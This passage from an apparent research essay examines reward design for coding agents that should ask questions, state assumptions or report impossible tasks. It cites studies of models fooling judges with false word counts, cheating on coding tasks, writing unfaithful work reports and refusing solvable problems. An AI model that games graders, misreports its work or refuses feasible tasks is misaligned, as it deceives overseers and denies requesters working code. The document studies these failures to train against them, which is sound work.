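g estimates q × p × L − c from the earlier rule, without anyone having to guess p or L. It measures the benefit to this particular agent, so it is 0 or less if the agent ignores the answer. g also changes during training. Once an agent has learned to look for the rounding rule in the shop's invoice code, asking the owner about it adds nothing. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring g while the agent learns, and trains a small second model to predict it. After training, the agent asks only if this model predicts a value above 0 for the best available question.

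Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT with a 4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks, none of them about coding, and it had the highest average score in all ten settings. In the setting that checks whether the agent asks about vague requests and proceeds with clear ones, CLEAT was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative and 66.7% for their version of the information reward. Its other leads were small. On questions with false premises, for example, CLEAT scored 61.3% and the best alternative 60.2%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between training runs.

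CLEAT's drawback is computing time. It needs at least four complete continuations for every point it evaluates, so the objection that led to CLARITI applies here too. The computing time seems manageable for short functions. For repository tasks, a trainer could measure g at a few points and use the results to check a score that takes less computation.

### Where simulated users differ from real ones

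An agent can learn to depend on a requester who always knows the answer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users, most of which made the tasks easier. The simulated users gave more details up front and complained less. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote and 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. Telling a model to behave more like the people improved some features but lowered the overall match from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

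*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Both studies are about customer service, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to coding.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 36 billion parameters on software issues. The model earned a bonus of 0.05 if the simulated user could answer all its questions from the full issue. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would send the user off to read code or documentation. Then 33 people with programming experience tried the agent. It asked questions in 98% of the sessions, and in 79% the participants found the number about right. But it also asked them more high-effort questions than the untrained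 model did, despite the penalty. Some participants complained that it asked generic questions and got into loops when a detail wasn't available. The training improved the conversation more than the code, since the trained agent fixed 71% of the issues and the untrained model fixed 70%.

These participants could see the full issue and the correct fix. A shop owner has neither, and may not know the vocabulary. *Talk2Code* (Yang, Xie and colleagues) simulates users from students outside computer science to senior developers, because a question that suits one group can baffle another. A developer can answer "Half away from zero or half to even?", but the shop owner may need to be asked "Should a refund of 2.50 be 2 or 3?" A trainer could have some simulated users reply "I don't know what that means" to the technical version, so that the agent learns to ask with an example.

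Simulated users can also know too little. If the hidden specification has no rule for an empty price field, the simulated user can only say so, and CLARITI's judge would mark the question as unanswerable, whereas the real owner could decide on a rule. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the full issue. I think this matters a lot for open decisions, because requesters often haven't thought about the case the agent raises, and penalizing such questions teaches the agent not to ask them. The remedy is to write answers to these questions into the hidden specification before training starts.

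### What agents don't learn from defective tasks alone

Rajput and Vogelstein's agents and CLARITI trained only on defective tasks, so they never saw a clear task, where the right number of questions is zero. The budget limits how many questions an agent asks, but it doesn't show the agent which tasks need them. Rajput and Vogelstein's agents did learn to ask more about problems with several defects, but their test set has no clear tasks either, so nobody knows how often they would ask needlessly.

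Sun and colleagues included one precise version of each task for every twelve vague ones. During training, the agent went from asking questions on 50% of the vague tasks to asking on all of them, but it still rarely asked on the precise ones. So a small share of precise tasks may be enough to prevent needless questions when those questions are penalized. However, the researchers made the vague versions in the same way as *Ambig-SWE*, where an agent could recognize many shortened issues by their style.

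None of these coding studies rewards an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. Some of the problems in HumanEvalComm are contradictory, but the simulated user always has the original, consistent specification, so one answer resolves the contradiction. An agent trained on these problems has reason to treat every contradiction as a mistake the requester can correct. If it reported a real contradiction, it would submit no working program and score 0. CLEAT's comparison wouldn't help with a test-based score, because neither asking nor proceeding can produce a program that passes, and g is 0.

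### Answering questions about a contradiction

A simulated user with no instructions for contradictory tasks may improvise. Models like to be helpful, so it might pick a winner that the hidden specification doesn't support. The trainer can prevent this with a rule:

- If the hidden specification settles the conflict, the simulated user names the requirement that yields.
- Otherwise, it confirms that both requirements stand. The agent should then write an infeasibility report.

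In the shop task, the trainer changed the test f(2.4)==2 to f(2.5)==2, which contradicts the test f(2.5)==3. The agent writes, "One test requires f(2.5) to be 3 and another requires 2. Which is right?" The hidden specification still has the original test and the words "halves go away from zero", so the simulated user replies, "It should be 3. The test that requires 2 is wrong." The agent can now write the function, but the training system has to grade it with the hidden tests, because a correct function fails the altered test. If the agent had nobody to ask, it should report the conflict instead.

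In the checkout task, the hidden specification contains both rules. The agent writes, "With shipping, a $49.99 cart costs more than a $50.00 cart, but adding items must never lower the charge. Can either rule change?" The simulated user replies, "No, both rules stand." The agent should then stop and report the conflict, with those two carts as evidence. If the agent asks again in different words, the simulated user should give the same answer, or the agent will learn to keep asking until the user gives in.

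Storing the answer with the task is safer than having the simulated user work it out each time. The trainer records which of the conflicting requirements can be relaxed, or that none can. The simulated user then only has to recognize whether the agent has asked about that conflict, and it shouldn't volunteer the answer. If the agent asks, "Is anything wrong with the requirements?", a strict simulated user asks which requirements it means. Otherwise the agent could open every task with that question and never look for a conflict itself.

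The simulated user should also reply "both stand" when the agent wrongly suspects a conflict, or the agent could learn to take those words to mean the task is impossible. For example, the agent might think that f(2.5)==3 and f(−2.5)==−2 conflict, although rounding halves up satisfies both. If the training set contains tasks like this one alongside the checkout task, the agent can't tell from the reply alone whether a task is impossible, and has to check whether any program satisfies both requirements.

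## Rewarding a stated assumption when nobody can answer

When a specification leaves a decision open and nobody can answer questions, an agent should usually state its assumption. Test-based reward gives it no reason to, because the hidden tests check only whether the agent picked the one reading they accept.

### Why a lucky guess beats an honest assumption

Suppose the rounding shop's description and repository don't settle how to round refunds. Of all the requesters who might have written them, 70% would want halves rounded up and 30% would want them rounded away from zero. This requester is one of the 30%, so the hidden tests include f(−2.5)==−3.

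Of eight attempts, six round halves up and state that assumption, and two round halves away from zero without saying so. Only those two pass, so training reinforces them and makes both rounding halves up and stating the assumption less likely.

Luck averages out over many such tasks, but the model still gets no extra reward for stating its assumption. Rounding up passes 70% of the time whether or not it states the assumption. If the trainer also penalizes long replies, leaving the assumption unstated gets a higher average reward.

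Tests from real projects often have this flaw. OpenAI points out that developers write a pull request's tests to validate one specific change, so they can be too strict for other valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. Question answering has a similar problem. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A²Search* that accepting only one answer gives models the wrong training signal, and they reward any of several valid answers.

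There are four main remedies:

1. Drop the tests of unspecified behaviour and score the program on the rest.
2. Keep a test suite for each reasonable reading, and run the suite for the reading that the agent named.
3. Have a judge model score the assumption.
4. Score an honest closing report separately from the program.

The table shows how they would score four attempts at the shop's task. In each attempt, the code correctly follows the chosen reading. In the last column, the first number is for the program and the second is for the report.

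| Attempt | One hidden suite | Open tests dropped | Suite per reading | Judge | Separate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds up and says so | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Rounds up silently | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Rounds away from zero and says so | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Rounds away from zero silently | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

### Dropping tests of unspecified behaviour

Under this rule, the trainer keeps a hidden test only if a correct program would pass it under every plausible reading. In the shop example, the trainer would keep f(2.4)==2 and drop f(−2.5)==−3. *Relic* (2026) states the principle as "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be." *GameLogicBench* (2026) turns it into a procedure in which the task's author lists every constant and rule that a test relies on and checks that each appears in the files the agent can see. If one is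 missing, the author must add it to the description or change the test.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this decision. Its tool audits programs that have already passed a benchmark. It writes further tests from the task description and keeps only those that the benchmark's reference solution passes. A program that fails one of these tests normally loses its pass. But if the description doesn't state the tested requirement, and most models with passing programs don't meet it, the tool reports a defect in the description instead. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, are underspecified.

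One of these tasks is to add a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log window. The flag could mean that the window is at the end, or that it is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. These readings differ only when the window is at the end and automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution uses the second reading, but all 30 audited programs use the first. A test of that case would have failed all 30 programs, although the task description allows the first reading.

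Dropping such tests avoids penalizing reasonable choices, but it doesn't reward stating an assumption. All four attempts in the table score 1. The majority rule can also excuse a shared mistake. Richter and Papadakis found that a model's samples often share one reading and can all be wrong. If most programs skip a requirement, that is therefore only weak evidence that it was optional.

A trainer can also remove too much. Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing programs violated a requirement that the existing tests had missed. The trainer should therefore remove only the assertion about −2.5 and keep the rest of the test.

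Disclosing the choice is sometimes better than dropping the test. A test that calls a new function needs the function's exact name, which the agent can't guess. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) discloses only names that the new code defines and the tests use, or that the tests define and the new code uses. On SWE-bench Pro, this meant 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a scheme modelled on the benchmark's own hints. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks with the short hints and 70.2% to 72.5% with longer ones. Disclosure works well for names, but disclosing the refund rule would remove the decision that the agent should learn to notice.

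### Keeping a test suite for each reading

The second remedy requires the agent to state its reading of the specification in a form a program can check. The easiest form is an example, such as "f(−2.5) returns −2". The training system then runs the test suite that matches that reading. The agent scores 0 if it states no reading, or if it says −2 but its code returns −3.

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 tasks that suit this method. Each has one open decision, two reference programs that resolve it differently, and an input for which their results differ. One task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its specification leaves open how to handle a negative radius. With a radius of −2, one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. Running any new program on that input shows which reading it follows, without a judge.

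It is important to check that the suites differ, because otherwise the agent could name one of the two readings, implement the other and still pass. Mitsui had three models write 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% contained no test that distinguished the readings.

If every interpretation earns the same reward, the agent can choose whichever is easiest to program. Suppose a request to "sync the orders" has a 70% chance of meaning a two-way sync and a 30% chance of meaning a one-way copy. The agent programs the sync correctly 60% of the time and the copy 95% of the time. Equal rewards would teach it to assume the copy, the less likely meaning, because it gets the copy right more often.

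Weighting by plausibility limits this. Let P(r) be the probability that the requester means reading r, and let s(r) be the agent's success rate when it implements r. The expected reward is

P(r) / max P × s(r)

where max P is the probability of the most plausible reading. The sync now earns 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 on average, and the copy earns 0.3/0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.41. Dividing by max P gives full marks to an agent that chooses the best reading and implements it correctly. But the incentive still fails if the sync is hard enough. At a success rate of 30%, the sync earns 0.30 and the agent does better with the copy.

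People who know the field can estimate the weights. Rough values are probably enough, since the weights only have to stop an easy but unlikely reading from scoring highest. The share of sampled programs that follow each reading is a poor source for the weights. In the log window task, it would give the reference author's own reading a probability of 0.

The list of readings can also be incomplete. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a model lists the plausible interpretations of a question and merges any that the same answer would satisfy. This removes duplicates but doesn't find readings that the model never considers. In eight of Mitsui's tasks, a program written without guidance matched neither reference. Three of those tasks had a route that the references didn't cover, and Mitsui removed them. In the other five, a reference differed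 in some unrelated way, such as the type of number it returned. A trainer should inspect programs that match no suite before scoring them 0.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, avoid the choice by training a model to answer every reading at once. One of their requests is for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model writes a database query for each reading. On ambiguous requests, its reward is the share of valid answers it covers, so covering one of two earns 0.5. On clear requests, its reward is the share of its answers that are valid, so a needless second answer also halves the reward. A coding agent can't deliver two versions of a repository so easily, but the same reward could apply to the readings it lists in its report.

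### Having a judge score the assumption

A judge can assess readings that the trainer didn't foresee. It answers three questions about each statement:

- Is it material, meaning that another choice would change the program's behaviour on an input that matters?
- Is it plausible for this requester?
- Does the code follow it?

A statement earns 1 if all three answers are yes and 0 otherwise. The statement "Halves go up, so a refund of 2.50 becomes 2" earns 1 if the code rounds that way.

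Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, similarly defines an implicit assumption as something the request doesn't state but the code treats as true, where some alternative would satisfy the request but behave differently. For "find two numbers that add up to the target", a program might assume that it should return the numbers' positions, or an empty list if no pair exists. Wu also lists the choice of a fast lookup table over a slower search. It is doubtful that this fits the definition, because the choice need not change the answer, so a judge needs an explicit rule on whether a difference in speed counts as a difference in behavior.

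Agents in training can learn to exploit a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They measured how often three stronger judges all disagreed when the training judge newly marked a criterion as met. With a weak training judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

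About a third of the errors came from criteria with several parts, where the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. The three questions above should therefore be separate criteria. In another third, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. The same error can happen with assumptions, because a judge that sees the code can work out the rounding rule and credit the agent with disclosing it when the agent never stated it.

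Requiring the judge to quote evidence helps it catch false claims. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answers met the criteria even when the requested explanation was missing. When a judge regraded the answers and had to quote supporting text, their score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When grading a stated assumption, the judge should quote the sentence that states it and the line of code that implements it.

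A judge that only adds points also encourages long lists. An agent can list 20 assumptions, including "I assumed Python 3" and "I assumed that prices are numbers", and put the refund rule seventeenth. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which criteria that reward the presence of a statement carried 90.2% of the weight. A judge using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims.

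The reward can count the useless statements too. If a task has K open decisions and the agent lists n assumptions, h of which name a different open decision, the score is

F = 2h / (n + K)

When a specification leaves one decision open, a response that names only that decision earns 1. Naming it as one of seven statements earns 0.25, and as one of 20 earns about 0.10. Seven is realistic, since when Mitsui had a model review requirements for open points, the model found the planted one in all 30 reviews but listed a median of seven points per review.

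K must include more than the decision the trainer planted. Wu's 180 tasks contain an average of 3.8 assumptions each, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for disclosing a real one the trainer overlooked. But trainers can't leave that count entirely to a model, because the best open-source set-up in Wu's study scored only 0.66 out of 1 at naming the same decisions as the reference list.

### Scoring an honest closing report separately

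The fourth remedy leaves the program's reward alone and adds another for the report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training of this kind. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a "confession" with three parts:

1. every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed
2. an analysis of whether it followed each one
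3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of the uncertainties. That score affects only the confession, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps that reward and earns more by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tried it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of the violations.

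In another experiment, a weak judge scored both outputs on a writing task with strict word counts. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false counts after its sentences, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is because an honest confession is easier to write and check than a convincing lie. Suppose an agent can solve a task 10% of the time and trick the tests 50% of the time. Tricking the tests earns more reward, but the agent can then show how it did so, and the judge can confirm it.

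The method works least well on ambiguous instructions. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that never identifies a second way to round −2.5 can't report that it chose one. Barak and colleagues' judge works without the right answer, but a trainer who deleted the refund rule knows what is missing and can mark down any report that doesn't mention it. The agent can then learn to look for open decisions as well as to report those it has already found.

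The method also still rewards a lucky guess, because the program's reward comes from one hidden test suite, so it works better combined with one of the first two remedies. The requester also has to receive the report, since a confession that only the trainer reads doesn't help the shop.

The judge has to check the report against a record of the agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One agent reported that its fix made sure the database tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. A detector that compared reports with the preceding work reached a macro-F1 score of 93%, about 13 points higher than the same model given a simple prompt.

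The request for a report must come after the code is final, because the model could infer from an earlier request that the specification leaves something open. *SWE-Clar* prevents a similar leak by saving the conversation when clarification ends and starting two separate runs from it. One run writes the software and the other answers questions about the requirements, so the questions can't influence the code.

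### Telling an assumption from a broken requirement

An agent can call anything an assumption, including a decision to ignore a rule. To check, the trainer needs two programs, one that follows the agent's choice and one that follows an alternative. The statement is a real assumption only if both programs meet every stated requirement and they differ on an input that matters. In the shop, with the visible test f(2.5)==3:

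| Statement | Its program meets all requirements | The alternative does too | They differ where it matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Halves go up" (alternative: away from zero) | Yes | Yes | Yes, at −2.5 | Real assumption |
| "Halves go to the nearest even number" (alternative: up) | No, it returns 2 for 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Broken requirement |
| "2.4 becomes 2" (alternative: 3) | Yes | No | Yes | Already settled |
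| "I used a helper function" (alternative: none) | Yes | Yes | No | Trivial |

The agent's own program must also behave as the statement describes.

The result depends on the input and the two programs. Mitsui found that models often propose an input that doesn't separate the readings. When asked whether a function that finds the smallest number may reorder its list, a model might suggest calling it on [3, 1, 2], but the function returns 1 either way. The trainer has to check the list afterwards to see whether it was reordered. The two programs can also differ because one has a bug. When Mitsui had two models construct such tests, they isolated the intended decision on 85% and 90% of the tasks.

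### When an assumption hides a contradiction

If the shop's tests require both f(2.5)==3 and f(2.5)==2, an agent might return 3 and write, "I assumed the second test was wrong." That response shouldn't earn credit as a stated assumption. It fails the check above because every program breaks one of the tests.

A stated assumption may still deserve credit as an infeasibility report if the agent says that the two tests are incompatible, doesn't call the task complete and hasn't edited either test. An agent that writes "I assumed the second test was wrong" has identified the failing test but hasn't explained why it fails, so it deserves partial credit at most. An agent that writes "I assumed halves round up" without mentioning the failing test deserves no credit.

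Barak and colleagues make a similar distinction when they grade confessions. They count a confession as good only if it admits the bad behaviour and concludes that an objective failed. Mentioning the behaviour elsewhere, for instance under "uncertainties", is not enough. A trainer can apply the same rule to the second test, which the agent should list as unmet.

Two cases need different treatment. If the requester has ranked the requirements, the agent deserves full credit for following the ranking and stating which requirements it didn't meet. If the tests only seem to conflict, as f(2.5)==3 and f(−2.5)==−2 do, an agent that assumes one of them is wrong has broken a requirement.

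### Asked, assumed or unaware

A trainer also needs to track how often an agent discloses its choices. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, offer a simple scheme for this. They studied research agents, which search for documents and write long answers, so their results don't concern code. They removed details such as the time period from research questions and had GPT-5.4 mini sort each response into one of three classes:

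- Asked: the agent requested clarification.
- Assumed: it recognized the gap, stated an assumption and went on.
- Unaware: it answered as if nothing were missing.

The grader also had to give a short quotation or paraphrase as evidence. "Unaware" was the most common class for all three agents. Agents that noticed a gap usually made an assumption instead of asking.

In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook mild gaps, which they can fill correctly anyway, and notice serious ones. The difference therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, though a trainer who compared the two groups' average scores could wrongly conclude that it should be penalized.

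The scheme needs some changes for coding agents. The grader in this study also saw the agent's reasoning, but a requester may see only the final report, so an assumption stated only in the reasoning should count as undisclosed. Reports that a task is infeasible need their own class. *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers everyday tasks, adds two more useful classes, one for agents that ask while continuing to work and one for agents that leave out the affected part without explanation. An agent that omits refunds from the shop's function without saying so belongs in the second class.

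The labels work better as a measurement than as a reward, because even a statement as vague as "I assumed standard rounding" would count as "assumed".

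## Setting rewards so that each response pays only where it is right

A trainer who can score questions, stated assumptions and infeasibility reports must still decide how much reward each should get relative to a working program. An agent is often unsure what kind of task it has, so training will favour the response with the highest average reward across all the tasks that look alike to it. A reward that is right for impossible tasks can therefore make the agent behave worse on clear ones.

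### When only passing tests pays

Under a test-based reward, a question or a report earns 0, while a program earns p on average, where p is its chance of passing. Writing code therefore never earns less than asking or reporting, and it earns more whenever the program has any chance of passing, even by a lucky guess or a trick.

Song and colleagues measured the effect in mathematics. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, cut some refusal rates by more than 80%. Afterwards, none of the four models refused more than 2% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set.

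Good habits learned earlier may not protect a coding agent from this incentive. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, then testing it on ImpossibleBench. Some copies of the model were first given "character training", which is meant to give a model stable values, but this did not prevent the cheating.

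### A reward table

The table gives one possible set of rewards. The impossible row is for tasks whose requirements nobody can change.

| Task | Silent code | Code with a stated assumption | Question that gets an answer | Question that gets none | Infeasibility report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Impossible | −1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

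The entries for code on possible tasks apply only to programs that work under some plausible reading. A program with a bug earns 0. A question that gets an answer earns the reward for the whole attempt, including the program or report that follows. Asking it reduces that reward by 0.1 if the question settles an open decision and by 0.3 if it was needless. A question that gets no answer ends the attempt.

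The right response is best in each row if these inequalities hold:

- Clear: silent code > assumption, question and report. There is nothing to disclose, so silence is right here.
- Ambiguous, with somebody to answer: question > assumption > silent code > report. If the open decision is too minor to justify a question, the first two should change places.
- Ambiguous, with nobody to answer: assumption > silent code, unanswered question and report.
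- Impossible: report > everything else. An assumption should also earn more than silent code, so that an agent that writes a program anyway still gains by disclosing what it did.

A false report earns −0.5 and an honest attempt with a bug earns 0, so an agent that finds a clear task hard can't gain by calling it impossible. In Song and colleagues' scheme, both earn 0, so a model that can't solve a problem loses nothing by refusing it.

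The reward for reporting a problem can also depend on the reason given. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, some of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, a bare "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. A small judge model compared the explanation with a stored one. A trainer who plants a defect in a coding specification can store a description of it and score reports the same way.

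The trainer knows each task's label, so the reward for a report can depend on that label. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of reasoning models, instead rewards stopping early by the same fixed amount on every question, and that amount controls how often the model stops.

Tricks need extra attention because an agent can cheat on possible tasks too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that checks coding attempts for suspicious steps and lowers the reward when it finds them. Closing known loopholes before training wasn't enough, since stronger agents may find shortcuts that are hard to anticipate.

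### When an unsure agent should report

Suppose nobody can answer questions, and the agent has narrowed a task down to ambiguous or impossible. Let x be its probability that the task is impossible. The expected rewards are

- assumption: 0.7 × (1 − x) + 0 × x
- report: −0.5 × (1 − x) + 1 × x

The report is better when 1.5x − 0.5 > 0.7 − 0.7x, which simplifies to x > 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545.

The same calculation works for any entries. Let W be what the agent loses by reporting on an ambiguous task instead of stating an assumption, here 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2. Let M be what it loses by assuming on an impossible task instead of reporting, here 1 − 0 = 1. The threshold is

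x* = W / (W + M)

| Change to the table | W | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1 | 0.545 |
| A wrong report costs nothing | 0.7 | 1 | 0.41 |
| An assumption on an impossible task earns 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| An assumption on an impossible task earns −1 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.375 |

If wrong reports of impossibility carry no penalty, the agent should report even when the task is more likely to be possible than not. If the agent gets generous partial credit for writing a program and stating its assumption on an impossible task, it should keep writing programs until it is 71% sure that none can work. Setting that reward to −1 makes reporting more attractive, but then an agent that writes a program anyway gets no more reward for disclosing its assumption than for hiding it.

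When somebody can answer, asking a question has an average reward of 0.9 − 0.2x. This is higher than the reward for stating an assumption at any x, and higher than the reward for a report until x reaches about 0.82. An agent that is unsure whether a task is clear or ambiguous should write code silently only if the chance of ambiguity is at most one third. Above that, it should ask a question if somebody can answer, and otherwise state an assumption.

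These thresholds are only useful if training actually moves an agent towards them. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, give some evidence that it does. They trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying reward for "I don't know":

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
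|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite was right 46.8% of the time, so its average reward for answering was 0.468 − 0.532, or about −0.06. It should switch to abstaining once the reward for abstaining exceeds −0.06, and it did switch somewhere between −0.25 and 0. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, so its average reward for answering was 0.35. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, it still answered most questions and probably abstained on the ones it found hardest. The pattern is clear, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

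Liang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong "I don't know", which corresponds to a wrong report. The results are percentages:

| Penalty | Solvable problems answered correctly | Solvable problems refused | Unanswerable problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| −0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| −1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

As the formula predicts, refusals of both kinds became more common when they carried no penalty. Doubling the penalty from −0.5 to −1 made little difference, possibly because of how training compares attempts.

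### Why an untried response is never learned

The common variant of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In its usual form, it also divides by the spread of the scores. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of attempts. A group with identical scores teaches the model nothing, so if all eight attempts at an impossible task are silent code, a penalty of −10 works no better than −1. If one of the eight is a report that earns 1 and the others earn −1, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.66. The report gets a weight of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so reports become more likely.

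The outcome therefore depends on the first few reports. If the agent reports with probability ε on each attempt, the chance of at least one report in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − ε)⁸, which is about 8% for ε = 0.01 and 0.24% for ε = 0.0003.

The second case has occurred in practice. On open-ended mathematics, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training, although it was prompted to do so when uncertain. After reinforcement learning it never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. The reward of −0.25 for abstaining may also have contributed, since it makes abstaining the better choice only when the chance of being right is below 37.5%.

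Adding another term to the reward can separate attempts that would otherwise all score the same, but the agent may learn the wrong thing from the difference. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) combines accuracy with a reward for efficient reasoning. If every attempt at an impossible coding task were silent code, the agent would learn from an efficiency reward to write silent code after less reasoning.

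Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the thresholds. If a group contains only two different rewards, the weights are the same whether those rewards are 0 and 1 or 0.69 and 0.70. Suppose an agent can't tell ambiguous tasks from impossible ones and chooses only between assuming and reporting. For the same split of attempts, an ambiguous task pushes it towards assuming as hard as an impossible one pushes it towards reporting, so the threshold is 0.5 whatever rewards the table gives, as long as they are in the right order. A trainer who wants a threshold of 0.545 can get it by subtracting the mean without dividing.

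When a group contains three or more different rewards, their sizes matter again, though less than they should. This may be why Liang and colleagues' first penalty had a large effect and the second a small one. Lowering the reward for a wrong "I don't know" from 0 to −0.5 ranked it below a wrong answer. Lowering it further to −1 only widened the gap.

Rescaling can also turn noise into a training signal. If a judge scores eight equally good reports between 0.701 and 0.704, the weights reflect those differences as if they were real. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), a paper on making models forget information, rounds a classifier's scores to two decimals for this reason.

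Changing one reward in the table also changes the weights of the other responses in the group. Suppose a group has one right answer (1), three wrong ones (−1) and four abstentions (0). The mean is −0.25, so the right answer is 1.25 above it. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 lifts the mean to 0 and reduces that gap to 1. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried raising the reward for abstaining on hard questions. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points, and their combined measure of abstention improved by only 0.15.

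They then left the rewards unchanged and adjusted the weight of each abstention after the rescaling. This beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Their adjustment is also wrong for infeasibility reports, because it grows as more of the model's attempts fail. A coding agent trained that way would learn to report tasks as infeasible when they are merely hard for it. The adjustment should depend on the task's label instead.

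### Getting the first honest reports

One remedy is to show the model examples before reinforcement learning starts. Liang and colleagues used 4,600, written by a larger model, with the reasoning and an explanation of what was missing. The table shows what each stage contributed, in percent:

| Training | Unanswerable problems refused | Refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0.6 |
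| Examples only | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to refuse but rarely to explain why, so an agent trained that way would write reports that a requester can't check. Training on further examples instead raised refusals to 78.4%, but the model then also refused 24.1% of the solvable problems.

The share of refusals among the training examples also has to be chosen carefully. Jha and colleagues first trained Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers, chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics questions, up from none, though some of that may be habit learned from the examples. Its correct answers fell to 35%, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone. In another version, the model answered "I don't know" about 60%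 of the time after training on the examples, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this. Jha and colleagues suggest using a smaller share of such examples.

Training a model on examples first doesn't guarantee a good start. CLARITI, the question-writing model in *Asking What Matters*, was trained this way, but most of its first question sets still failed the check for redundant questions.

A prompt can also show the model that it may refuse. Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable. Without any training, refusals of unanswerable problems rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, and 44.4% came with the right reason. Song and colleagues ended every question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The instruction has to appear on every question, because including it only on impossible tasks would reveal which ones are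 impossible. Even with the instruction, their smallest model hardly learned to refuse.

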